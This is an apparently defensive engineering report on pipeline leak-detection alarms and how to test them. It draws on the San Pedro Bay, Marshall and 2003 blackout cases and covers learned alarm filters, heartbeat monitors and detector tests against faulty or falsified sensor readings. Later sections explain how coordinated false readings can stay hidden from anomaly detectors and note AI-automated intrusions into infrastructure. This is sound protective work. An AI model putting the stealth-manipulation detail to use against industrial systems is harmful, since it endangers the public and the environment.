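Software also suppresses alarms. An alarm server may merge repeated alarms into one entry, hide those below a certain priority, or show an alarm only if the condition lasts. A leak alarm wrongly merged into an entry that reads "communication fault, 40 alarms" is easy to overlook. If the server stops, operators receive no alarms, just as they would on a day without faults.

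A shift operator can also hear a real alarm in the control room and dismiss it as false. Equipment tests won't find this problem, because all the equipment has worked. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) studied SCADA on liquid pipelines in 2005 and found that the main issue in the accidents it had investigated was the delay between a shift operator recognising a leak and starting to limit it.

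### Eight alarms in San Pedro Bay

The San Pedro Bay Pipeline ran 17 miles from the offshore Platform Elly to a pump station in Long Beach. In January 2021 two container ships dragged their anchors onto it in a storm, and nobody told the operator, Beta Offshore. Cracks grew in the damaged steel until the pipe leaked on 1 October. The NTSB's *Anchor Strike of Underwater Pipeline and Eventual Crude Oil Release* (2024) gives the sequence of events almost minute by minute.

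The control room had already had two other problems that day when the first leak alarm sounded at 16:10. A fault in a tank that separates water from oil had sent up to 100 times the usual amount of water into the line, and staff had fixed it only at about 16:00. The microwave link to shore also kept dropping out, with six communication-loss alarms in one two-hour period.

| Leak alarm | Minutes since pump restarted | Pump stopped | Pump restarted |
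|---|---|---|---|
| 16:10 | – | 17:10 | 17:40 |
| 17:52 | 12 | 17:53 | 19:03 |
| 19:15 | 12 | 19:42 | 20:29 |
| 20:39 | 10 | 20:43 | 21:12 |
| 21:23 | 11 | 21:24 | 21:44 |
| 22:01 | 17 | 22:33 | 23:15 |
| 23:30 | 15 | about 02:20 | 05:11 |
| 05:28 | 17 | 06:04 | – |

The two shift operators attributed the first alarm to the extra water. They left a pump running for an hour, saw the software's leak indicators rise, and stopped the pump to let the line settle. The software estimated the leak's location from two pressure meters about 17 miles apart and placed it at "Mile 0", on the platform itself. A colleague inspected the pumps, the meters and the pipe down to the waterline, but found nothing because the leak was miles away under water. Each inspection that found nothing made the alarms seem more likely to be false.

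At about 20:00 the pipeline superintendent, who had been called in while off duty, restarted the leak-detection software. The alarms cleared, then returned ten minutes after the pump started again. During the seventh alarm, staff compared meter readings by hand for two hours and found that 16 to 20 more barrels an hour were leaving the platform than reaching the shore. They stopped the pump and sent a boat along the route in the dark with a spotlight and flashlights. The crew found no oil, and pumping resumed. At 08:09, in daylight, the same boat found a sheen a mile and a half long.

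Staff had shut down and restarted the line seven times by the final pump stop, about 14 hours after the first alarm. An estimated 588 barrels (93 m³) leaked. PHMSA determined that only about 34 barrels had escaped by five minutes after the first alarm. Beta's written procedure called, in bold red letters, for a shutdown whenever the software indicated a leak.

The day-shift operator told investigators that he took the first alarm for an ordinary loss of communication, because "it happens to us all the time". The NTSB compared leak alarms with communication-loss alarms and found no correlation. Even without a correlation, if communication-loss alarms arrive at random, three an hour on average, about one leak alarm in five will come within five minutes after one of them.

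The table shows that the leak alarm came back 10 to 17 minutes after every restart. A random radio fault would be unlikely to produce such regular timing. A start-up disturbance might produce it, since flows at the two ends disagree for a few minutes after a pump starts. But the manual comparison began more than an hour after the last restart and still showed missing oil.

The NTSB attributed the response mainly to insufficient training. The shift operators had never practised on a simulator and had no formal training on the leak-detection system, which the company taught in a course it considered to be for software maintenance staff. The day-shift operator had slept only about two hours before his shift, but the NTSB did not think fatigue explained his decisions.

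Two outside warnings never reached Beta that night. A ship's crew reported an oil slick to the Coast Guard at 18:30, and a US government satellite detected a possible slick at 18:58. The national reporting centre passed the reports to other agencies but had no duty to inform Beta.

### A plausible explanation at Marshall

Enbridge's Line 6B, a 30-inch crude-oil pipeline, ruptured near Marshall at 17:58 on 25 July 2010, during a planned shutdown. According to the NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), several alarms reached the control centre in Edmonton, Canada, within seconds, and a severe leak alarm followed within five minutes.

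Enbridge employed analysts to judge whether the software's leak alarms were valid. The analyst on duty attributed the alarm to column separation, a vapour bubble that forms where liquid does not fill the pipe. The alarm then cleared, which reassured staff, but it cleared because these alarms always did once the oil stopped moving. The next shift's operator and shift lead later said that nobody had told them about the alarm.

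That shift restarted the line at 04:04 and again at 07:20, and the leak alarms returned both times. An hour into the first attempt, oil was entering at about 396,000 gallons an hour, while the terminal at the far end had received 71,062 gallons in total. A bubble could explain the shortfall only until incoming oil filled the gap, which a shift lead had calculated would take about 20 minutes. When an hour went by without the pressure recovering, staff should have rejected that explanation. Instead the second analyst called the alarm "false", and a supervisor agreed to another try. The shift operator said during the night that he might have a leak, and the terminal operator also raised the possibility.

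The two restarts pumped out 81% of the 843,444 gallons that escaped. Residents had been reporting the smell to emergency services since 21:25, but the control centre learned of the oil only when a gas-utility worker called, more than 17 hours after the rupture. Staff started closing valves within five minutes of the call.

Past experience had made the wrong explanation easy to accept. Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice* reports that the line had had three column separations in the previous 12 months. Pipeline expert Richard Kuprewicz told the outlet that 99 in 100 leak alarms are false. His figure is a rule of thumb rather than a measurement, but at anything like that rate, an operator who dismisses every alarm will nearly always be right. This is alarm fatigue, and telling operators to be more vigilant does little to change how often the alarms are false.

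### The alarm server that stopped in 2003

On 14 August 2003, shift operators at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, stopped receiving alarms from their control system. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* traces the failure to the alarm program, which stalled shortly after 14:14 while processing a single alarm. New data piled up behind that alarm and overflowed. The control system kept collecting valid measurements and sending them to neighbouring companies, but it raised no more alarms and had none to warn operators that the alarm program had failed.

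Switching to the backup server did not restore the alarms. When the main server failed at 14:41, the software moved to the backup with the alarm program still stalled, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Both failures automatically paged the IT staff, who did not tell the control room. They restarted the main server at 15:08, and its diagnostics showed every expected process running, even though the alarm program was still frozen. Nobody asked the shift operators whether alarms were arriving.

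At 14:32 a neighbouring utility phoned FirstEnergy about a line that had briefly tripped. FirstEnergy's staff had no alarm or log entry for it, and they relied on their outdated picture of the grid to discount this and later calls. They learned of the alarm failure at 15:42, 88 minutes after the last valid alarm. By then three major transmission lines were out. A fourth tripped at 16:05:57, and the blackout spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario. The alarm failure was one of several causes, and trees had caused the first three line failures. But the Task Force concluded that cutting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line tripped could have prevented the wider blackout, and operators needed to know about the problem to do that.

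### What a learned alarm filter adds

A learned alarm filter is a model that estimates how likely each alarm is to be real, based on the alarm and the readings around it, and hides those below a cut-off. It does roughly the job of Enbridge's analysts. It can consider pump starts, valve positions and communication faults together, and it applies the same standard at any hour.

Suppose a control room watches ten pipelines and receives 1,000 leak alarms a year, of which two are real. The filter passes 5% of false alarms and 95% of real ones. The shift operators will then see

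998 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.95 = 51.8

or about 52 alarms a year, roughly one a week. One in 27 of these is real, compared with one in 500 before. But the chance that the filter hides at least one of the year's two real alarms is

1 − 0.95² = 0.0975

or about 10%. Over ten years, with 20 real alarms, the chance rises to 64%. To bring the yearly figure down to 1%, the filter would have to pass 99.5% of real alarms, and it would take 598 test leaks without a miss to support that claim at 95% confidence.

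Whether the filter makes the pipelines safer depends on how operators respond to the alarms that remain. If shift operators act on 70% of the real alarms when they see all 1,000 alarms, and on 90% when they see only 52, then a filter that lets through 95% of real alarms raises the share acted on from 70% to 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%. If the two response rates are 92% and 95% instead, the filter lowers that share from 92% to about 90%. These percentages are invented, and a company would have to measure its own, because a vendor's figure for alarm reduction doesn't show how operators respond.

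The 95% is hard to establish. A company with two real leaks a year has few examples for training the filter, and the label on each past alarm usually records what the shift operator decided. If an earlier leak went unnoticed, its alarm will be labeled "false", and the filter will learn to hide others like it. The filter also learns which conditions usually accompany false alarms. At Marshall the first leak alarm came during a shutdown, and at San Pedro Bay it came on a day of communication faults, so a filter trained on either company's history would probably have scored that company's alarm as false.

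When a leak sets off repeated alarms, the filter has several chances to let one through, but those chances are not independent. Seven of the eight alarms at San Pedro Bay came soon after a restart, and most, if not all, gave the same wrong location, so a filter that hid one would probably have hidden most of the others.

Tests of the alert filter should add simulated leaks to data recorded during steady flow, start-ups, shutdowns, communication losses and product changes, and report results separately for each condition. Labels for real past alarms should come from repairs, inspections or metered withdrawals where possible.

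### Counting alarms and sending test ones

The simplest check is to count the alarms at each stage. Every alarm gets a number when the detector raises it, and each later stage logs that number with the time. In one month, the detector might raise 83 alarms and the server might receive all 83. The filter might then hide 79 and pass four, but the screen might show only three. One alarm has disappeared between the filter and the screen, and engineers can identify it by its number. Comparing the logs also reveals a rule that discards only leak alarms, whether a technician created it by mistake or an intruder created it on purpose. The detector's own log must be stored where the alarm software cannot alter it.

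The count does not show whether anyone would respond. To test this, engineers send alarms clearly marked as tests through the whole chain. One safe way is to set up a dummy pipeline in SCADA, with simulated meters and no connection to any pump or valve. A simulated leak on the dummy line makes the detector raise an alarm, which travels the same route as a real one. Readings from real lines do not change. The control room agrees to the test beforehand, and the engineers check that no automatic shutdown depends on the dummy line.

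The tester records when the detector raises the alarm, when the alarm appears on the screen, when the shift operator acknowledges it and when the operator takes the first step in the written leak procedure. On a dummy line, that step can be a telephone call announcing the shutdown. Timing needs to continue after the acknowledgement. After the fifth alarm at San Pedro Bay, the shift operator stopped the pump within about a minute, which would count as a fast response, but restarted it 20 minutes later.

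Engineers should test when alarms are most likely to be missed, such as at shift changes, at night, during a flood of other alarms, and while the backup system is running. They should also test after every restart of the alarm server. In 2003, such a test would have shown FirstEnergy's staff at 15:08 that the restart had not worked.

A marked test alarm can show whether alarms reach operators, but not how well operators judge them, because the label shows that it isn't a leak. Testing judgement requires a simulator in which unmarked leaks occur among realistic false alarms. A good exercise might include a communication fault, a wrong location on the screen and a colleague with a convincing innocent explanation. To judge the filter, the company can run the exercise once with it and once without it, then compare the response rates. An unannounced fluid withdrawal tests both delivery and judgement.

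US rules already require exercises that could include this kind of test. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Control room management*, which covers hazardous-liquid pipelines, requires simulator or tabletop training, as well as team exercises with the other people who would work with shift operators in an emergency. Those people played the decisive part at Marshall. The NTSB found that Enbridge's pipeline operators, analysts, shift leads and supervisors had never trained together.

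### A signal that proves the alarm path is alive

Occasional test alarms leave long gaps. Less than two hours passed between the stall at FirstEnergy and the loss of the fourth transmission line, so a single daily test at a random time would have had only about an 8% chance of falling in that window. A heartbeat, which is a regular signal sent along the alarm path, fills these gaps because a separate monitor sounds a warning if the signal fails to arrive.

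The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) now requires grid operators, under its standard *TOP-010-1*, to have a monitor that notifies the control room when the alarm processor fails. Its standard *IRO-018-1(i)* requires the same of the coordinators who oversee whole regions. *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives heartbeat and watchdog monitors as examples, and explains that a stall in the alarm processor must not also stop the monitor. An earlier draft called for an "independent" monitor, but NERC dropped that word, so the monitor may run inside the system it watches.

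For a pipeline, a small separate device with its own power supply and horn is the safer choice, because FirstEnergy lost both its servers within a quarter of an hour. A heartbeat that only confirms that the alarm program is running can repeat the mistake of FirstEnergy's diagnostics. The signal should start as a change in a dummy reading, which the program has to process and turn into an alarm. With one signal a minute and a warning after three misses, FirstEnergy's control room would have known that its alarms had failed by about 14:18 instead of 15:42.

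Engineers test the heartbeat by breaking the path in the test copy. They freeze the alarm program while leaving the server running, then stop the server, then cut the link to the screens, and time how long the warning takes in each case. They also need to confirm that the warning reaches the shift operators, because FirstEnergy's automatic pages went only to the IT staff.

A heartbeat signal usually bypasses the learned filter, because the filter might otherwise suppress it. The heartbeat can therefore arrive on time every minute while the filter suppresses the alert for a real leak.

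### Checking hidden alarms against later events

Someone has to check later whether the alarms that nobody acted on were real. The Code of Federal Regulations requires companies to identify, at least once a month, safety-related points that have had their alarms inhibited, generated false alarms, dropped out of SCADA's regular polling or held manually entered values for longer than the work required. A utility's presentation published by the South Dakota Public Utilities Commission describes how staff go through the ten most frequent alarms each month and check false, stale and inhibited ones with a SCADA analyst.

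A monthly review works well for finding inhibitions that someone forgot to remove, but it would not have helped on Line 901, where the inhibition coincided with the rupture. Leak alarms therefore also need a check at every shift change, in which the outgoing operator reads out each alarm that has been shelved, inhibited or explained away, and gives the reason. At Marshall, this would have told the people about to restart the line about the 18:03 alarm.

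Beta's procedure also called for a monthly review of false alarms, so a review alone is not enough. The reviewer needs evidence from outside the control room, such as repairs, inspection results, public complaints, reports to the authorities and the monthly reconciliation of volumes. An alarm should be labelled "unexplained", not "false", until evidence has ruled out a leak. The records also need to be kept, because a small leak may be discovered more than a year later, as one was at Upper Makefield.

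In the worked example, the filter hides about 948 alarms a year, or 18 a week. At ten minutes each, reviewing them all takes about three hours a week, which a company has time for. Checking a random tenth of them would save most of that time but would find a hidden leak only one time in ten.

Reviewers should also check the explanations staff gave for alarms. If staff blamed communication faults for 30 leak alarms, reviewers can test whether leak alarms are more common just after such faults, as the NTSB did for San Pedro Bay. If they aren't, all 30 alarms need another explanation.

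### Filters that keep hidden alarms within reach

A control room can still have good reason to filter alarms. On the day of the 2003 blackout, the regional grid coordinator's system registered FirstEnergy's equipment tripping, but staff missed the alarms. According to the Task Force, they had to look up which line each alarm referred to, and another tool was listing several hundred potential problems at around 15:00. People also silence alarms themselves when the software lacks a good filter. The shift operator on Line 901 asked for the inhibition so that he would stop receiving alarms while he dealt with a routine problem. A filter that silenced only the alarms from that problem might have let through the one that could have helped reveal the rupture.

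The safer designs change how prominently an alarm appears, and never delete it. A tester can check for these features:

- The filter moves doubtful alarms to a second list that the shift operator can open at any time, with the readings and the reason for each.
- Shelving expires by itself, at the latest at the end of the shift, and silencing one group of alarms leaves leak alarms on.
- A hidden alarm returns to the main list if the imbalance grows or the condition persists.
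- If the filter stops or loses its data, every alarm goes through.

Repeated alarms should have a separate rule. For example, the filter could be required to show the third alarm that it would otherwise hide from the same pipeline within four hours. At San Pedro Bay, this rule would have put the 19:15 alarm on the main list even if the filter had hidden the first two. In the worked example, if the 948 hidden alarms fall at random across the ten pipelines, the rule adds only about one alarm a year to the main list. In practice, false alarms come in bursts, so the number will be higher. The company can measure it by running a year of its own alarms through the test copy.

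## Testing for false sensor data

A false reading can stop the detector from raising an alarm, leaving shift operators without one to respond to. If the outlet meter on the example line reads too high, the balance counts some of the leaked oil as delivered, and a test of the software alone finds nothing wrong.

### Ordinary causes of a false reading

Most false readings probably come from ordinary faults. Drift is an error that grows slowly as an instrument ages, wears or collects deposits. Miscalibration is an error that a technician introduces, for example by adjusting a meter against a faulty reference. A wrong scaling factor introduces an error later, when a controller or SCADA system converts the instrument's signal into cubic metres per hour.

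Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems*, give the conversion for a flow meter at a small water treatment plant built for research:

reading = (raw − raw minimum) × (unit maximum − unit minimum) / (raw maximum − raw minimum) + unit minimum

A raw value of 7,790 on a scale from −15 to 31,208 represents about 2.5 m³/h on a range of 0 to 10. All four limits are settings that someone can enter incorrectly. Suppose the outlet meter on the example line has a range of 0 to 1,250 m³/h, and a technician who replaces the controller enters 1,260. Operators then see 1,008 m³/h when the true flow is 1,000. The meter's own display is still correct, so an inspection at the meter would not find the error.

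Engineers can often identify the cause by plotting the average imbalance against flow and date. This scaling error shrinks to 4 m³/h when the flow halves. An offset in the meter's zero point stays the same at every flow, and drift changes from week to week even if the flow is steady.

The direction of the error affects how soon anyone notices it. If the outlet meter reads 8 m³/h too low, the leak-free imbalance averages 8 m³/h and sets off a false alarm about every four hours, so someone will soon check the meter. If it reads 8 m³/h too high, the imbalance averages −8 m³/h and false alarms practically stop. Operators are therefore likely to find errors that cause false alarms but leave errors that hide leaks uncorrected.

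### A 15 m³/h leak behind a biased meter

Suppose a leak of 15 m³/h opens while the outlet meter reads 8 m³/h too high. The line takes in 1,000 m³/h and delivers 985, but the meter shows 993, so the imbalance averages only 7 m³/h. The chance of an alarm in any one hour is

P(Z > (10 − 7)/3) = 0.159

and the average wait is 1/0.159, or about 6.3 hours, compared with about one hour for a true meter. The average loss rises from about 16 m³ to 15 × 6.3, or 94.5 m³.

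| Outlet meter reads too high by (m³/h) | Average imbalance (m³/h) | Chance of an alarm in any one hour | Average hours to alarm | Average loss (m³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 95% | 1.05 | 15.8 |
| 4 | 11 | 63% | 1.6 | 23.8 |
| 8 | 7 | 16% | 6.3 | 94.5 |
| 12 | 3 | 1% | 102 | 1,530 |

An error of 4 m³/h does little harm here, but the loss grows sixteenfold between 8 and 12 m³/h. A tester who tries only one size of error could easily conclude that the detector handles false data well or that it's useless, depending on the size chosen.

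A second alarm limit at −10 m³/h would help. A line can't deliver more oil than it takes in for long, so a persistently negative imbalance points to a bad reading. With the outlet meter reading 8 m³/h too high and no leak, that limit would raise an alarm after about four hours on average. It helps only if the meter goes wrong before the leak starts, because once the line is leaking, the imbalance averages 7 m³/h, far above the lower limit.

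### Documented cases of deliberate falsification

There are few public accounts of people deliberately falsifying readings, and they give little detail. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's alert *Internet-accessible industrial control systems (ICS) abused by hacktivists* (October 2025) describes three incidents. Intruders tampered with pressure values at a water facility, which degraded service to its community. At an oil and gas company, they manipulated an automatic tank gauge and set off false alarms. At a farm, they manipulated temperature and humidity levels in a grain-drying silo, which could have become unsafe if not caught in time. The alert does not specify whether the intruders changed sensor readings, controllers' target values or alarm limits, so not all three incidents necessarily involved false sensor data.

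A clearer example emerged in May 2026, when Lyngaas reported for CNN that US officials suspected Iranian hackers of breaking into tank gauges at petrol stations in several states. In some cases the hackers changed the displayed readings but not the actual amount of fuel. The intrusions are not known to have caused physical damage, but officials and private experts warned that access to a gauge could in theory let someone hide a leak.

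The joint advisory on Iranian-affiliated intruders, which described manipulated operator displays, also cites an FBI account of one site where the intruders kept the controller logic that downstream equipment needed but overrode the instructions that kept conditions within safe limits. This matters for testing because much of the plant could have gone on behaving normally. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stated that organisations had reported "software-based mechanical sensor tampering", which could cover changed readings, scaling or calibration.

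Attacks in July left water utilities without monitoring and control, and some of these also caused flooding or loss of pressure, according to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). In those cases, staff lost their readings instead of receiving false ones.

The warnings of late 2026 are mainly about break-ins. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on 5 December, describes automated intrusions and data theft in several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October ("super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI). Skinner (2026) reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, some at critical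 infrastructure organisations. More intruders may therefore reach industrial systems, but neither account shows that more of them are falsifying readings.

These cases show that falsification happens, but they are not enough to estimate how often. None involves a pipeline leak that intruders hid behind false readings, and operators might record a successful attempt as a faulty meter. This uncertainty matters little for a basic bias test, since an error of 8 m³/h delays the alarm by the same amount whatever caused it. It matters more when deciding how much effort to spend on testing several false readings at once, which an intruder can coordinate.

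### Several readings that are wrong together

A high or low limit checks only whether a value is possible, and an outflow of 993 m³/h is possible. Comparing sensors is a stronger check, but it works only if at least one reading differs from the rest. For two flow meters that normally agree, the score from principal component analysis is 50 if one reads 10 m³/h too high, but zero if both do.

Faults can cause such errors too. A wrong reference voltage in a controller can shift every analogue reading it collects. Blakely's neural detectors missed nearly all errors of this kind on the sodium loop, although the best classical detector caught them. Erba and Tippenhauer (2020) found in *No Need to Know Physics* that three of four published detectors for industrial control systems could no longer detect anomalies reliably when some of the readings were deliberately falsified.

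*Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) measured how common these blind spots are, using recordings from a laboratory hydraulic rig with 17 sensor channels. One set of models estimated the condition of the rig's cooler, valve, pump and accumulator from the readings, while a detector based on principal component analysis checked the same readings for anomalies. The researchers looked for false readings that made a failing part seem healthier than it was.

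The detector did well on the usual kind of test, raising false alarms on 3.18% of normal cycles and flagging 82.8% of random single-channel errors. Chebolu and colleagues then examined groups of one to four channels. In 64.7% of the combinations of channel group and judgement, small coordinated errors could change the judgement without changing the detector's output, at least to a first approximation.

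Blind spots arise partly because a group of channels can have more independent errors than the detector has numbers to check them with. The detector reduced each cycle to eight numbers. Each channel could be wrong by a constant amount and by a percentage, so a group of four channels had eight independent errors. When the detector computed four numbers or fewer, most groups had more errors than numbers, and at least 98.9% of the combinations had a blind spot. A version that kept all 85 available numbers had no blind spots. It isn't necessarily a better alarm, though, because it also picks up all the ordinary variation in the data, which will probably force engineers to set a higher threshold.

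In the same study, two published neural detectors, GDN and TranAD, had no complete blind spots but responded only weakly in some directions. Each test revealed between 24 and 39 vulnerable combinations.

### Which sensors to check first

A system with 17 sensors has 3,213 possible groups of one to four, far too many for engineers to inspect by hand. Chebolu and colleagues rank the groups by what they call the visibility margin:

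margin = smallest possible (change in the detector's output ÷ harmful change in the decision)

A margin of zero means that the readings can lead to a wrong decision with no visible sign.

Suppose the company that runs the example line calculates its oil deliveries from the outlet meter, and its detector checks only inflow minus outflow. If both meters read 1 m³/h too high, the calculated delivery is also 1 m³/h too high but the balance doesn't change, so the margin for that pair of meters is zero. Now suppose the company adds a check of the inlet meter against the falling level in the supply tank. An outlet reading that is 1 m³/h too high is then hardest to detect when the inlet reads 0.5 m³/h too high, which leaves a discrepancy of 0.5 m³/h in each check. The square root of the sum of the squares of these discrepancies gives a margin of about 0.71.

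Chebolu and colleagues prove that adding an independent check can never lower the margin. They also tested this on crop statistics with five data sources, where six of the 31 possible groups of sources had blind spots. Adding a direct check on fertiliser use reduced that number to two, and adding another on the area planted reduced it to zero.

The margin depends on the decision as well as the sensors. For one pair of temperature and vibration sensors on the hydraulic rig, the margin was more than 400 times larger when the models assessed the cooler than when they assessed the accumulator. A supplier's claim that its detector "protects" a sensor therefore means little unless the supplier specifies the decision.

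The researchers tested the ranking on 680 cases they had set aside, 94 of which were real failures. They divided the data in five different ways and counted the failures that each ranking found.

| Order of checking | Failures in 10 checks | In 25 | In 50 | In 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 3 | 6 | 13 |
| Closest to the alarm threshold first | 2 | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| Greatest influence on the decision first | 4 | 8 | 13 | 16 |
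| Smallest visibility margin first | 4 | 9 | 13 | 15 |

The figures are medians over the five divisions, each with about 136 cases. A hundred checks cover nearly three-quarters of a division's cases, so by then even checking in random order does about as well.

Checking the most influential sensors first worked about as well as using the margin, and it is much easier. On the example line, this means starting with the flow meters, because an error of 1 m³/h in either changes the imbalance by 1 m³/h every hour. The margin also shows the engineer which relation between sensors the detector fails to check, but it does not give the probability of a failure. Across all operating states combined, the margin had almost no correlation with the harm done. The checks in the study were computer trials on a laboratory rig, whereas a pipeline company might have to send a technician to a remote station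 for each one.

### The largest error that can stay hidden

A detection rate depends heavily on which false readings the tester chooses. Urbina and colleagues found that the same detectors would have scored 100% on one set of falsified data from their water plant and 0% on another. They proposed measuring the largest difference between the reported and true values that can go undetected over a fixed period. The tester plots this difference against the average time between false alarms. If two detectors raise false alarms equally often, the one with the smaller undetected difference is better.

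A check on the example line could compare the outlet meter with the rising level in the receiving tanks. If the hourly difference scatters by 3 m³/h and an alarm sounds above 10 m³/h, there is again a false alarm every 97 days. In the worst case, the difference stays just under the limit every hour, and the meter overstates deliveries by nearly 240 m³ a day without setting off an alarm. The daily limit of 34 m³ gives the same rate of false alarms but reduces the worst hidden error to about a seventh of that amount.

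Running both tests would roughly double the false alarms. Raising the limits slightly, to about 10.6 m³ an hour and 38 m³ a day, would bring the combined rate back to one false alarm every 97 days.

The daily total is a simple example of a test that keeps a history. Urbina and colleagues used a running sum:

S = max(0, previous S + |difference| − allowance)

The alarm sounds when the sum S passes a limit. Ordinary noise is usually smaller than the allowance, so S keeps falling back to zero, but a modest, persistent difference makes it climb.

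They compared the running sum with a test of single readings on a tank that overflowed if the hidden error in its level reached 0.3 m. The single-reading test could let the tank overflow unless they set the threshold so low that it produced many false alarms. The running sum prevented a spill at a setting that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes.

That is more than eight false alarms a day from one tank, which no control room with a weekly false-alarm limit would accept. The estimate comes from eight hours of normal operation, so it rests on only about three false alarms. The experiment is good evidence that keeping a history helps, but it gives little indication of how much protection a company could get at an alarm rate its operators would tolerate. *Limiting The Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016), a conference paper on the same research, states only that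 a good combination of detectors can reduce the impact "in several cases".

Urbina's measure assumes an adversary who knows every detail of the detector, so it gives an upper limit for drift or a scaling mistake. The table's delays for the biased meter are a better guide to what will usually happen in those cases.

### Adding false readings to recorded data

The engineers start with the test copy's recordings that already have leaks added. They should run each trial twice, with the same leak starting at the same moment, once with true readings and once with false ones. Any extra delay in detecting the leak is then due to the false readings.

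The **bias test** adds a constant error to one sensor at a time, in both directions and in several sizes. The engineers re-estimate the smallest detectable leak for each size of error. On the example line, the smallest leak detectable in an hour rises from 15 m³/h when the outlet meter is accurate to 23 m³/h when it reads 8 m³/h too high. This is more useful than a pass or fail because it shows how much leak detection ability remains.

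A constant error in a temperature sensor does much less harm, since the balance uses only the change in stored volume. But if the line holds 10,000 m³ of oil that expands by 0.08% per degree, a temperature reading that suddenly jumps by 1 °C shifts the imbalance by about 8 m³ in that hour and has almost no effect afterwards. The tests for pressure and temperature sensors should therefore include jumps as well as constant errors.

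The **drift test** adds an error that grows slowly, such as 0.1 m³/h a day in the outlet meter, which reaches 8 m³/h after 80 days. The engineers note when any check first reports a problem and how large a leak the error could hide by then. If the hourly errors are independent, the daily average of the imbalance has a standard deviation of 0.6 m³/h. A limit of 1.8 m³/h either side of zero on that average would usually catch the drift within 18 days, while a 15 m³/h leak would still set off the main alarm in about 1.2 hours. A learned detector that retrains on recent data needs particular attention because it may come to treat the drift as normal.

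The **coordinated test** changes several readings so that they still agree with each other. It makes sense to group sensors by the equipment they share. For example, all readings that pass through the outlet station's controller form one group, because a single fault or intruder there could alter them all. The engineers can take consistent values from a transient model. The test aims to find which groups the detector fails to cross-check, so they don't need to search for the changes that are hardest to detect.

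*False Data Detection for Fog and Internet of Things Networks*, a 2019 study, offers a useful pattern for keeping track of single-sensor trials. The researchers applied four types of false data to every sensor in turn, which made 48 experiments. For each one they recorded whether the system detected the problem, how long it took and whether it identified the right sensor. The last of these matters in a control room, where staff who know only that "something disagrees" may end up blaming the wrong meter. (One of the four types was a replay of old readings, which needs its own tests.)

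When errors grow slowly, the share of time steps flagged can understate how well a detector catches attacks. In *AI-Driven Problem Solving for Cyber-Physical Systems Security*, a 2026 study on simulated data, the detector flagged only 22.4% of the abnormal time steps but caught every attack at least once, after 19 steps on average. The researchers conclude that testers should report events caught and time to detection. This is sensible for slow ramps because their first steps are almost normal.

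But the detector also flagged 2.3% of normal steps. The shortest attack lasted 80 steps, and if false alarms came independently, the chance of at least one in 80 steps would be

1 − 0.977⁸⁰ = 0.84

A detector that flagged steps at random at that rate would "catch" most of the attacks. This calculation is only rough because the detector tested is designed to look for errors that persist, and its short average delay suggests that it did better than chance. Testers can check how many detections might be due to chance by running the same scoring on stretches with no false data and reporting both results.

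### Physical relations between readings

A company can catch many false readings by checking them against the laws of physics. Erba and Tippenhauer divide such checks into three kinds, which test whether readings from different sensors at the same moment fit together, whether each reading follows plausibly from the one before, and whether each sensor shows its usual average and noise. The last kind causes false alarms unless engineers keep it up to date, because ordinary drift also changes a sensor's average.

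Tanks offer one of the simplest physical checks. The level changes at a rate of

(inflow − outflow) / base area

If 1,000 m³/h flows into an empty tank with a base of 500 m², the level rises by 2 m an hour. If the outlet meter reads 8 m³/h too high, the level calculated from it rises an extra 16 mm an hour, or 80 mm over a five-hour fill. A gauge that is accurate to a few millimetres will show the difference. The check fails if someone draws oil from the tank without metering it, or if the gauge reading is itself false, as in the petrol station intrusions.

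Pressure gives a rougher check. In turbulent flow, the pressure lost to friction rises roughly with the square of the flow. If the example line loses 30 bar at 1,000 m³/h, it should lose about 30.5 bar at 1,008 m³/h. Cooling the oil by a couple of degrees can have the same effect, so a pressure check won't reveal an error of 8 m³/h. An error of 50 m³/h should change the loss by about 3 bar, which is much harder to attribute to a small temperature change.

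Such comparisons work only if some part of the system can be trusted. According to Urbina and colleagues, engineers who can trust two of three components (the sensors, the controller, and the pumps and valves) can detect false behaviour in the third. If they can trust only the controller, false readings may go completely undetected. Urbina and colleagues also recommend comparing readings from different controllers, since an intruder who has taken over one may not be able to alter related readings elsewhere. On the example line, comparing the inlet and outlet stations is therefore more useful than comparing two sensors at the outlet.

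### Second instruments and field calibration

A second outlet meter makes a constant error easy to see. If each meter has random noise of 2 m³/h, the daily average of the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 0.6 m³/h, so an error of 8 m³/h stands out on the first day. Identifying which meter is wrong requires a third, which can do so unless two of the three share the same fault.

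Shared faults are the main weakness of redundant instruments. Two meters of the same model may collect the same deposits, and a technician may calibrate both against the same bad reference. If both signals go through one controller, a scaling mistake or an intruder there can alter both. Duplicating the controllers doesn't solve this. The research plant had a backup for each of its six main controllers, but Urbina and colleagues found that the backups neither prevented nor detected falsified readings. Tests of a redundant pair should therefore include an error in one instrument and, separately, the same error in both.

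In field calibration, a technician sends the same flow through a meter and an independent reference device, such as a pipe section of known volume, and compares the results. This can find a bias that both meters share, if the reference is accurate enough. A portable meter accurate to 1% could be off by 10 m³/h on the example line, so it can't confirm or rule out an 8 m³/h error.

The technician also has to compare the reference with the value that the detector receives. If they check only the meter's display, they will miss the mistake of 1,260 for 1,250. Also measuring the raw electrical signal shows whether the error arises in the meter or after it. The technician should repeat the comparison at more than one flow rate, because a zero error and a scaling error can cancel each other out at a single rate.

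Calibration also detects only the errors present when the technician visits. If the outlet meter drifted by 0.1 m³/h a day and a technician calibrated it once a year, it would be wrong by more than 8 m³/h for about 285 days of the year. If an intruder changes readings only between visits or only at night, the technician may find nothing wrong.

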